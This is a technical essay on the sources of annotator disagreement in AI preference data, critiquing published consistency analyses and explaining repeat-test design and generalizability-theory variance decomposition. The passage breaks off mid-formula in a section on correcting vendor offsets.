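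People may answer systematically even when they know nothing about the subject. In a study by Schuman and Presser, 26% to 31% of people gave opinions on two laws that almost nobody had heard of. Many supported the Monetary Control Act because they assumed from its name that it would curb inflation, when it dealt with bank regulations. Similarly, annotators who don't understand a technical answer may consistently judge it by how confident it sounds.

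### Preferences constructed while answering

People who have some opinion, but not a settled one, often construct a preference while they answer. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose A over B but give B the higher rating, and that they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate". An annotator comparing answers about cleaning a carpet may prefer the more direct one after just spilling wine, but the more thorough one after reading about bleach damage.

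Inconsistent labels still contain some information. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on that preference can be reasonable. They object to treating a weak preference the same as an answer with no preference behind it, or one that depends on the wording or order of the options.

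### Unstable ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all these problems in two public datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants didn't see. The researchers deliberately gave no definition of a good response, so this was descriptive annotation. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts.

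Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted ratings of these prompts that differed by at least 15 points as inconsistent.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity (identical texts score 1) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
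| Pairs with a gap of 15 points or more | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different responses, which is what the dataset was meant to record. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), PRISM participants gave the responses they chose an average of 81.7 points and the rest 54.1, so a 15-point gap between two different responses is unremarkable.

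The median of 56.4% is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 19.9%. It is much closer to the 54.9% that an appendix reports for 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold. Most of those pairs are probably different responses to the same prompt, because each conversation began with up to four responses.

In PluriHarms, all 673 observations come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts differed in harm in four of those pairs. In one of the four, one prompt asks about gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other about gaining the trust of teenagers. The appendix shows that 219 of the rating gaps were larger than 15 points, and 106 of these were in the direction the researchers considered correct.

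### The 44 repeated items

The strongest evidence is 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | An ordinary reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
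| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of inconsistent cases, so it doesn't mean that 57% of PRISM's ratings, or even of its repeated ratings, are non-attitudes. The paper doesn't report how many identical items got similar scores.

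The classification also depends on the coders' judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The coders classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, largely because of that criterion. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and the coders classified none of those as non-attitudes. These results are weak support for the paper's broader claim that missing preferences are common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment.

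Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can easily produce the same short greeting twice. Someone who had to choose between identical replies might have lowered one slider to pick a winner. Those scores would still be useless as preferences, but the interface would be the cause. Responses were also matched without regard to the earlier conversation, and a polite "You're welcome!" may deserve a lower score after bad advice.

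### Reworded requests

Ghafouri and colleagues found that 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points within the three PluriHarms pairs they considered equivalent. One annotator gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

The rate was 24.2% for the reactor pair, 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 5.0% for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Both Goldman Sachs prompts averaged 6.2 points, so most people had little room to give them very different scores.

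One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. That judgment is doubtful for the software pair, because only one prompt says that the weaknesses won't be exploited and only the other asks for detailed steps. For a pair about self-injury, the same researcher expected a stated safety purpose to lower the harm rating. Similar prompts in PluriHarms may also differ in harm by design, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, graded from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two.

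Nobody rated exactly the same prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much people's ratings vary when the wording stays the same. If 10% of people would have moved more than 30 points on identical text, rewording would account for less than half of the 16.7% who moved that far.

### Does inconsistency make people lenient?

The reversal of 18.6% of majority harm judgments, mentioned earlier as an effect of removing annotators, also comes from PluriHarms, but it isn't based on repeated or reworded items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

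$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of that annotator's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1. Those with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more lenient.

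But prompts within a theme can differ greatly in harm, so someone who separates mild requests from dangerous ones will get a higher ratio. Strict annotators can also get a low ratio because their ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose two annotators rank ten prompts in the same order, and each would repeat their own ratings exactly. The strict one always gives 40 points more than the lenient one, up to the limit of 100.

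| | Ratings within the theme | Ratings of other prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.38 |
| Strict annotator | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.17 |

The strict annotator looks more than twice as consistent only because three ratings are at the top of the scale. Dividing by the annotator's own variance doesn't solve this, since the other ratings can still vary. This effect runs in the same direction as the real correlation, but we don't know how much of that correlation it explains.

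The 18.6% figure is probably a mistake. According to the appendix, 17 majority labels flipped when the researchers used only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, while 17 and 11 together make 18.7%. Using a random half of the annotators would also flip some labels, but the paper doesn't report how many. A developer who filtered annotators by this ratio might mostly remove those with a more permissive view of harm, which is a difference in values.

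### Inattention and better noise models

A few careless annotators are unlikely to have caused all the inconsistencies. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and that they vary with content and wording. Lapses are still possible, since PluriHarms had three attention checks among more than 150 prompts, and a person can pass all three and still misread the prompt about boron. Lapses probably explain the high scores for responses that only repeated the prompt.

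Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a richer statistical model, such as one that gives each annotator a reliability number, isn't enough to deal with the noise because its causes need different remedies. They say a developer should exclude non-attitudes, ask for constructed preferences more carefully, repair a faulty instrument and train on genuine preferences. This is convincing, because a low reliability number doesn't show which of these is needed. They also argue that ordinary noise models can't handle errors that lean toward leniency, but this depends on the doubtful inconsistency ratio. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting labels by these measures improves a reward model.

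### Designing a repeat test

A developer can avoid most of these problems by planning the repeats in advance.

1. **Choose the repeats at random.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items. If five people label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Choosing only disputed pairs would make annotators look less stable than they are.
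2. **Vary the spacing.** People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 20 items in between, and separate sessions where possible. But PluriHarms participants took a median of 65 minutes over 150 prompts and a questionnaire, so 20 prompts took them less than nine minutes. A better design randomly assigns some repeats to the same session, some to a week later and some to two weeks later. A sharp drop after the first session suggests that memory was inflating the repeat rate. A further drop between one and two weeks suggests that people are changing their minds or learning on the job.
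3. **Swap the responses in half of the repeats.** Someone who always clicks the left response will look perfectly consistent if the order never changes and perfectly inconsistent if it always does.
4. **Keep everything else the same.** Use the same guidelines and screen, don't tell annotators which items are repeats, and give no feedback on those items in between.
5. **Collect enough repeats for the purpose.** Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 per annotator to judge individuals. Suppose a developer drops anyone who matches on fewer than 14 of 20. About 6% of people who guess every time would survive, and about 9% of people who truly repeat 80% of their choices would be dropped. With 100 repeats each, both errors would be rare.
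6. **Report the repeat rate beside the agreement between annotators on the same pairs.** The two together are the starting point for estimating variance components, which divide disagreement among its sources.

Checks of whether annotators repeat their answers often use small samples. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The paper calls this high stability, but with only 24 cases, the 67% repeat rate for overall similarity has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

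Running the whole task again shows how stable the dataset is. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), agreement among raters differed by 0.21 between two repetitions of one task. A developer who ran the task only once couldn't know whether its agreement figure was typical.

### Consistent answers to different questions

If one annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" and another always reads it as "emotionally supportive", both will pass every repeat test. They will keep disagreeing about which of two condolence letters is more helpful, even if both would rather receive the warmer one. Repeating the question can't test measurement invariance, the condition that a question or criterion means the same thing to all the groups compared.

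Psychologists often express the condition with a simple equation for a rating $x$:

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is how much of the quality the person sees in the response, $\lambda$ is how strongly that affects the rating, $\tau$ is the starting point and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Comparing the average ratings of two groups makes sense only if $\tau$ and $\lambda$ are the same in both. If two groups see the same quality but $\tau$ is one point higher in one group, their averages will differ by one point even though their opinions don't differ. Researchers estimate these numbers from several questions about the same quality, so a single "which is better?" label isn't enough.

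**Differential item functioning** looks for individual items that behave differently across groups. Suppose annotators in two countries mark 30 responses as helpful or not, and one response politely refuses a medical question. The analyst compares people who marked the same number of the other 29 as helpful. If 70% of them in one country and 40% in the other call the refusal helpful, that item functions differently. With enough data, the analyst can fit

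$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + bs + cg + d\,sg$$

where $P$ is the probability of marking the item helpful, $s$ is the person's score on the other items and $g$ is 0 for one country and 1 for the other. If $c$ differs from zero and $d$ doesn't, one country is more favorable to the item at every score. If $d$ differs from zero, the gap depends on the score.

This shows where annotators in the two countries disagree, but not why. They may define "helpful" differently, or they may agree on the definition and disagree about whether an AI should answer medical questions. The method also misses any difference that affects all 30 items equally, because such a difference also shifts the score used for matching.

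**Anchoring vignettes** correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. King and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate their own situation and those of several fictional people, whose descriptions were the same for everyone. In their best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico, where voters had recently removed a party that had ruled for decades. The order reversed when the researchers compared each self-rating with the same person's ratings of the fictional people.

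For preference data, the vignettes could be three fixed answers about carpet stains, one weak, one middling and one strong. Three annotators rate these answers and a new one from 1 to 5.

| Annotator | New answer | Weak | Middling | Strong | Place of the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | Between middling and strong |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Between middling and strong |
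| Cara | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Equal to middling |

Ana's raw ratings agree with Cara's and differ from Ben's, but after the adjustment they agree with Ben's, because he differed from her only in grading more harshly.

The method assumes that people grade the vignettes and the new answer by the same standard, and that everyone sees the same quality in each vignette. The second assumption fails if annotators read "helpful" differently, but a developer can learn from that failure. The developer could include a warm, vague vignette and a cold, thorough one, then see which one each annotator calls more helpful. Asking separately which one they would rather receive shows whether annotators disagree about what "helpful" means or about what they want.

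**Cognitive interviews** are the most direct way to learn what annotators think a criterion means. An interviewer has them label a few pairs while thinking aloud, then asks questions such as "What does 'helpful' mean to you here?" and "Would a correct answer that upset the user be helpful?" Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 people. Questions about meaning are less likely to mislead than "Why did you choose this one?", because people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* showed this by secretly swapping the responses people had chosen between.

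Twenty interviews can show that annotators read "helpful" in three different ways, but they are too few to show how common each reading is. To measure this, the developer can ask every annotator after labeling to pick their reading in a short multiple-choice question, and store the answers with the labels. If annotators who chose the same reading agree with each other much more than with other annotators, the criterion probably needs a definition. Randomly assigning definitions to new annotators would test whether the different readings caused the disagreement.

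## Estimate how much disagreement each source explains

Tests of wording, vendors and repeat answers produce results on different scales. A 14-point shift between wordings and a 75% repeat rate, for example, don't show which source causes more disagreement. A developer who runs the tests on the same response pairs can combine the results in one model that divides the variance of the labels among the sources.

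### The model

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced generalizability theory in 1963 to study whether a measurement would hold up under different conditions, such as another examiner or another day. A facet is a condition that could have been different, and researchers use the theory to estimate how much variance each facet adds. In preference data, the items being measured are pairs of responses, and the facets are the instruction wording, the vendor and the annotator.

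Suppose annotators judge each pair on a scale from −3 (the left response is much better) to 3 (the right response is much better). The model for one label $y$ is

$$y = \mu + I_i + (WI)_{wi} + (VI)_{vi} + (AI)_{ai} + e$$

- $\mu$ is the average of all labels.
- $I_i$, the item effect, is how far the average preference on pair $i$ lies from $\mu$, taken over all wordings, vendors and annotators.
- $(WI)_{wi}$, the wording-by-item effect, is how far wording $w$ shifts the preference on that pair.
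- $(VI)_{vi}$, the vendor-by-item effect, is the same for vendor $v$.
- $(AI)_{ai}$, the annotator-by-item effect, is how far annotator $a$ consistently departs from other people at the same vendor on that pair.
- $e$, the residual, is the part of the label that the annotator wouldn't repeat under the same conditions.

The effects are "by item" because a wording that favors long answers pushes labels toward the longer response, which is on the right in some pairs and on the left in others. If the developer randomizes positions, these shifts roughly cancel in the overall average.

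When people rate responses one at a time, some give higher scores to everything, which may only reflect a different use of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* therefore counts only the person-by-item part of the variation as personal, meaning differences between people that change from item to item.

Statisticians call this a model with crossed random effects. "Random" means, for example, that the model treats the annotators as a sample and estimates how much annotators like them vary. "Crossed" means the same items appear under every wording, at every vendor and with many annotators.

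A simple version of the calculation needs only two correlations. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people rated the same faces twice. For gender, the average correlation was 0.87 between a person's own two ratings and 0.79 between different people's ratings. The gap of only 0.08 reflects stable personal differences. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37, a gap of 0.25.

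### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer collects labels for the same items under two wordings and at two vendors, and has some annotators label items twice. The labels' total variance is 3.50. The developer calculates covariances, which measure how much two sets of labels rise and fall together across the items. Two labels share an effect only if they share the condition that causes it.

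| Source of the two labels | Effects they share | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotator asked twice under one wording | Item, wording, vendor, annotator | 2.50 |
| Different annotators, same wording and vendor | Item, wording, vendor | 2.00 |
| Different annotators, same wording, different vendors | Item, wording | 1.90 |
| Different annotators, wordings and vendors | Item | 1.50 |

Subtracting each covariance from the one above it isolates one effect at a time. The residual is the total variance minus the highest covariance, 3.50 − 2.50 = 1.00. The item variance of 1.50 is common to everyone, so the remaining 2.00 of the total variance looks like disagreement.

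| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 1.90 − 1.50 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Vendor | 2.00 − 1.90 | 0.10 | 5% |
| Annotator | 2.50 − 2.00 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Unrepeatable answers | 3.50 − 2.50 | 1.00 | 50% |

Even the 25% attributed to annotators may depend partly on the wording. If it didn't, labels from the same annotator under two wordings would have a covariance of 1.50 (item) + 0.10 (vendor) + 0.50 (annotator) = 2.10. If the developer finds only 1.90, the missing 0.20 comes from differences between annotators that change with the wording. For example, two people might disagree about which answer is "more complete" but agree about which is "easier to use". That leaves 0.30, or 15% of the disagreement, as a stable difference between people.

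The covariance between different annotators at the same vendor, under different wordings, provides a check on this result. It should be 1.60, from the item and vendor effects. If it is only 1.50, the vendor effect also depends on the wording, and that dependence accounts for half of the missing 0.20.

### What the data must contain

Each subtraction requires a particular overlap in the data.

| To isolate | The developer needs |
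|---|---|
| Wording | The same items under at least two wordings, with random assignment |
| Vendor | The same items at two or more vendors under the same wording |
| Annotator | The same people labeling the same items twice under one wording |
| Annotator differences that depend on wording | The same people labeling the same items under both wordings |

Without repeats, the developer can't calculate the 2.50, so the annotator and residual parts merge into a single 1.50, or 75% of the disagreement. An analyst might call all of that "subjectivity" when only a third of it is stable. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) had one observation for each combination of conditions, and notes that it therefore can't separate the most detailed interaction from residual error.

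Repeats that come too soon cause the opposite error. If annotators' memory of their earlier answers raises the covariance from 2.50 to 2.80, the share of disagreement attributed to annotators grows from 25% to 40%, even though their preferences are no more stable.

If each vendor used only one wording, the developer would have the 2.00 and the 1.50 but not the 1.90, and couldn't tell how much of the 0.50 difference came from the wording and how much from the vendor.

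If everyone saw the same wording, the effect of that wording would look like agreement about the items. *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error* (2026) found a similar problem in a self-description questionnaire with positively and negatively worded statements. When the analysis left out the effects of wording, people's scores looked more accurate than they were.

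Each annotator needs to work under only some of the conditions. In *Estimating stochastic survey response errors using the multitrait-multierror model*, Cernat and Oberski tested eight forms of six questions about immigration, but each person answered only two forms, about 30 minutes apart on average. The forms varied the direction of the statement, the order of "agree" and "disagree", and the number of points on the scale. A labeling project could likewise ask each annotator to relabel a few items, some under the same wording as before and some under the other wording.

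### Where more labels help

The same variances show how to make an average label more dependable. Generalizability theory calls this a decision study. For $n_w$ wordings, $n_v$ vendors and $n_a$ annotators per item, with each annotator labeling the item once, the generalizability coefficient is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_{WI}/n_w + \sigma^2_{VI}/n_v + (\sigma^2_{AI} + \sigma^2_e)/n_a}$$

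Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one effect. A value near 1 means the averages would hardly change with new wordings, vendors and annotators.

In the example, ten annotators with one wording at one vendor give $G$ = 1.50 / (1.50 + 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.15) = 0.70. Even an unlimited number of annotators would raise $G$ only to 0.75, because they would all share the same wording and vendor effects. Splitting the ten annotators between two wordings raises it to 0.77 at no extra cost. Splitting them is worth doing only if the wordings differ in tone but not in subject.

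### Binary labels

The example uses a numeric scale, but most preference datasets record only which response the labeler preferred. For such data, subtracting agreement percentages gives the wrong share of disagreement for each source.

Suppose the labels in the example are hidden strengths of preference, with a normal distribution centered on zero, and the developer records only whether each one favors the left or the right response. For two labels whose hidden strengths have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected agreement is

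$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

The correlation is the covariance divided by 3.50, which gives these rates:

| Source of the two labels | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Same annotator asked twice under one wording | 75.3% |
| Different annotators, same wording and vendor | 69.4% |
| Different annotators, same wording, different vendors | 68.3% |
| Different annotators, wordings and vendors | 64.1% |

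Unrepeatable answers cause an estimated 50% of the disagreement, and wording causes an estimated 20%. Dividing the disagreement rate for an annotator's repeated labels (24.7%) by the rate for labels that differ in everything (35.9%) would instead put the share for unrepeatable answers at 69%. The same method would put the share for wording at 12%.

Analysts can avoid this by estimating the variances on the hidden, or latent, scale that the Bradley-Terry formula already assumes. Binary choices can't determine the units of that scale, so analysts fix the residual variance by convention, at 1 in a probit model or about 3.29 in a logistic one. The shares are still meaningful, but they depend on the assumed shape of the distribution.

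### What the shares depend on

With only two wordings, the 20% applies to those two and is weak evidence about wording in general. If wordings differ only in how strongly they favor long answers, the developer has just two values from which to estimate how much wordings vary. If the variance estimate is 0.40, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 400. With ten wordings and the same estimate, the interval would be about 0.19 to 1.33. Collecting more labels under the original two wordings doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

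A developer with two vendors can likewise report results for each one instead of treating them as a sample of all vendors. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026) proposes this approach for comparing labels of posts from different social media platforms. It estimates the variances separately on each platform, using the ratings coders gave before settling their disagreements.

Chance can also make an estimate negative. If the covariance were 2.03 between vendors and 2.00 within a vendor, the estimated vendor variance would be −0.03, although a true variance can't be negative. Analysts usually report such an estimate as zero. The zero means that the data can't distinguish the vendor effect from noise, and it doesn't prove that the vendors are the same.

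The share of variance due to disagreement also depends on the choice of items. If the developer replaced pairs that have an obvious winner with close ones, the item variance might fall from 1.50 to 0.50. Disagreement would rise from 57% to 80% of the total variance even if every other part stayed the same. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, personal taste made up 59% of the stable variance for speech directed at infants and 75% for speech directed at adults.

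Wording's share of disagreement also depends on the mix of labels in the dataset. The 20% applies to two labels that differ in wording, vendor and annotator. If a dataset came from one vendor and used the two wordings equally, two annotators chosen at random would have the same wording half the time. Wording would then contribute 0.20 to a total disagreement of 1.70, or 12%.

The 15% that is stable across both wordings may still include differences in how people read the criteria, so differences in what people want could explain less than 15%.

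### Ratings of AI outputs

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) contains one of the few full decompositions published of people's ratings of AI outputs. Eight language models summarized 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on how well it captured the sentence's emotion.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Annotator (some rate everything higher) | 29.1% |
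| Annotator-by-sentence | 22.9% |
| Sentence | 7.3% |
| Residual | 32.6% |

Interactions involving the language models make up most of the rest. The first two rows, 52% of the variance, would disappear from pairwise preferences, because an annotator's generosity to every summary of a sentence cancels out when that annotator compares two of them. The annotators also rated each summary only once, so the residual mixes stable taste for particular summaries with answers they wouldn't repeat. These figures therefore don't mean that half the variance was conflicting preference between models.

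A conventional test, which treats these three annotators as the only ones of interest, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated the annotators as a sample of possible annotators, none of the differences was significant.

Part of the disagreement came from length. One annotator gave 0.33 points more for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no significant preference. We can't tell from the study whether the first annotator liked having more emojis or thought more were needed to capture an emotion.

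In Sadab and Sakhawat's decision study, $G$ for the ranking of the models was 0.336, and they estimate that reaching 0.8 would take 27 annotators. With only three annotators, no number of extra sentences would be enough. The estimate of 27 is probably too low, because they treat the observed spread in the models' average scores as real, when the annotators disagreed about the models enough to produce a bigger spread by chance. The standard estimate of the variance between models would be negative, so these data don't show that any number of annotators would produce a dependable ranking.

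### An experiment with two instructions

The closest published match to the worked example is a study of beauty, *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016). In it, 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, then rated them all again a week later. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to rate by her own taste or by what other people would like. The table shows percentages of the total variance, and small session effects make up the rest.

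| Source | Art, own taste | Art, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 15.9 | 17.9 | 44.7 | 50.7 |
| Person-by-item | 46.5 | 38.2 | 25.7 | 19.2 |
| Person | 13.2 | 10.8 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| Residual | 22.6 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 19.6 |

Telling people to judge by others' taste reduced the person-by-item share, but most of it remained. People evidently differ in what they think others like, perhaps because they assume others share their taste. A large person-by-item share therefore doesn't prove that people are reporting their own preferences.

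The instruction affected judgments of art less than judgments of faces by one measure, but more by another. Personal taste fell less for art as a share of stable variance, while the person-by-item variance itself fell by 28% for art and 20% for faces. Leder and colleagues, who conclude that the effect was smaller for art, reported no margins of error for either comparison.

The study also allows a rough estimate of the wording-by-item effect, which Leder and colleagues don't report. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 across the faces but only 0.64 across the artworks. Combined with the variances, these correlations imply that the instruction's effect on particular items made up about 5% of the total variance for art and almost none for faces. Both figures come from one pair of instructions, so they are weak evidence of how much other wordings would matter.

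### When the instrument matters most

Much larger effects are possible. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) applied generalizability theory to preferences that AI models state about themselves, such as whether they would accept being shut down. The study used eight models, 15 outcomes and five ways of asking, ranging from a forced choice to an exchange rate between outcomes. Three models gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five.

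Of the variance between models' preferences, 87.6% depended on how the models were asked, and only 12.4% was common to all five methods of asking. In the worked example, 40% of the variance between annotators (0.20 of 0.50) depended on the wording.

Hung also ran the analysis on artificial data with no instrument effect. In 95% of those runs, the value produced by chance was 36.5% or lower. A developer should run the same check, since a figure of 40% from a small study might be little more than noise. Hung's 87.6% is well above that level, but it comes from AI models answering very different kinds of question, so it can't be used as an estimate for human annotators.

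### Background, items and definitions of error

Demographic information usually explains only a small part of the variance in labels. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analyzed ten sets of labels for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Annotators' backgrounds, which in some datasets included their attitudes and behavior, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The texts being labeled explained up to about 70%, and roughly 25% to 70% remained unexplained.

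Value differences could still be large, since people with the same background can want different things. The analysis also measured only whether some groups gave higher ratings overall, so it could miss group differences that ran in opposite directions on different texts. The unexplained disagreement includes these differences, along with unstable answers and any effects of the instrument.

The share of disagreement that each source explains also depends on what researchers count as an error. Chew and colleagues analyzed a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another, for 500 sentence pairs. Two months later, the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own. If an error is a label that departs from the consensus, differences between sentence pairs explain about 14% of the variance on the latent scale, and differences between annotators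 explain 2%. If an error is a label that the annotator later rejected, sentence pairs explain almost none of the variance and annotators explain 30%. The estimates for annotators are very uncertain because there were only four of them.

Survey experiments that change several features of a question at once also let researchers compare sources of error. In the immigration study, random error was the largest source, ahead of the effects of scale length and of the direction of the statements and answers. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* (2025) found that 76% of the variance in Finnish voters' answers reflected their positions and 23% was random error. It varied the length and direction of the scale but not the wording of the proposals. These percentages also describe differences between people who answer the same question, so they can't be converted into shares of disagreement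 about pairs of chatbot responses.

### No general percentage for alignment data

No published study appears to give a general estimate of the share of disagreement in alignment data that comes from wording, vendors, unstable answers or values. Chew and colleagues say that few labeling datasets have the repeated and crossed labels needed to fully separate the sources of disagreement. Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and found that researchers who model it have paid too little attention to the effects of the task.

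To support a claim such as "30% of disagreement reflects values", researchers need to report which wordings and vendors they compared, which items they used, and how many people labeled the same item twice. If nobody varied the wording, the 30% may include disagreement caused by the wording.

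## Correct, model or recollect the data, and report how it was made

The right remedy for disagreement depends on its source, and each remedy has a cost.

| What the tests showed | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Revise the instructions and relabel the affected pairs | New labels for those pairs |
| Two legitimate instructions | Separate the labels, or give the reward model the instruction as an input | A reliable record of which instruction produced each label |
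| A gap between vendors | Estimate the gap from shared pairs and adjust for it | Paying two vendors to label the same pairs |
| Answers people don't repeat | Collect more labels per pair, or allow ties | Several times as many labels for close pairs |
| Stable value differences | Keep the distribution and choose openly how to combine it | More annotators per pair, and a decision that some users will dislike |

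### Rewrite unclear instructions and relabel

Only pairs whose labels could have depended on the unclear rule need new labels. If the rule was about length, pairs of equally long responses can probably keep their old labels. The developer should relabel a random sample of those pairs too, to check that nothing else changed.

Developers can find the affected pairs more easily if annotators recorded the rule behind each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* calls this guideline-centered annotation. Annotators see the rules but not the final categories, and match each item to the rules that apply. Researchers then use a predefined table to convert the rules into categories. If a rule changes, the developer can look up the items tied to it, and no one has to relabel items if only the table changes.

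In the experiment with subjective and objective sentences, the two annotators who recorded rules disagreed about which rule applied 115 times. In 66 of those cases their rules still led to the same category, so ordinary labels would have hidden the disagreement. Recording rules is slow, taking about 150 minutes per 100 sentences compared with 60 for ordinary labeling. It also fits preference data imperfectly, because someone comparing two responses knows that one will count as better. The developer would have to ask for the choice and the rule together, and the paper warns that people may then choose first and find a rule afterward.

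The main danger in rewriting guidelines is defining too much. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how UCLA researchers who sought high agreement on categories of television violence ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The danger is greatest for descriptive datasets, which become less useful as the guidelines replace annotators' own judgment.

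### Keep legitimate instructions apart

When two instructions ask different but reasonable questions, the simplest remedy is a separate reward model for each. The alternative is one model that takes the instruction $w$ as an input:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A,w) - r(B,w))}}$$

In the earlier example of annotators told to favor detail or brevity, this model could score a different response higher under each instruction instead of scoring the two equally. It could also use all the labels to learn about qualities that both instructions reward, such as accuracy. The developer still has to choose which instruction to use when training the language model.

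Text classifiers provide some evidence that models can use written rules this way. *Let Guidelines Guide You* trained models to judge whether a given rule applied to a text, on six tasks: five kinds of unfair contract terms and a dataset of sexist comments. Models that read the rule's text did better on all six than models that treated each rule as a numbered category, but they beat ordinary classifiers, which never saw the rules, on only two.

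The instruction given to the reward model has to be the one that the annotator followed. *PIRA* (2025) gives a reward model evaluation instructions in several phrasings, which a language model generated and people then revised. Varying the phrasing may make scores less sensitive to wording, but it can't separate labels that came from different guidelines. *Omni-Reward* (2025) comes closer, because its annotators compared responses under written criteria.

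An instruction-conditioned model can also learn to ignore the instruction. If labelers used one instruction for ordinary questions and the other for harmful requests, as in HH-RLHF, the model can infer the instruction from the prompt alone. The developer should collect some labels for the same pairs under both instructions, then check that switching the instruction changes the model's predictions in the same way it changed people's choices.

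### Correct a vendor's offset

Poll aggregators face a similar problem when polling organizations lean in different directions. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, combined 66 polls by five organizations from the months before Australia's 2004 election. Differences between organizations accounted for 41% of the variation in the results. The model for poll $i$, taken on day $t$ by organization $j$, is

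$$y_i = \alpha_t + \delta_j + \text{sampling error}, \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_{t-1} + \text{random daily change}$$

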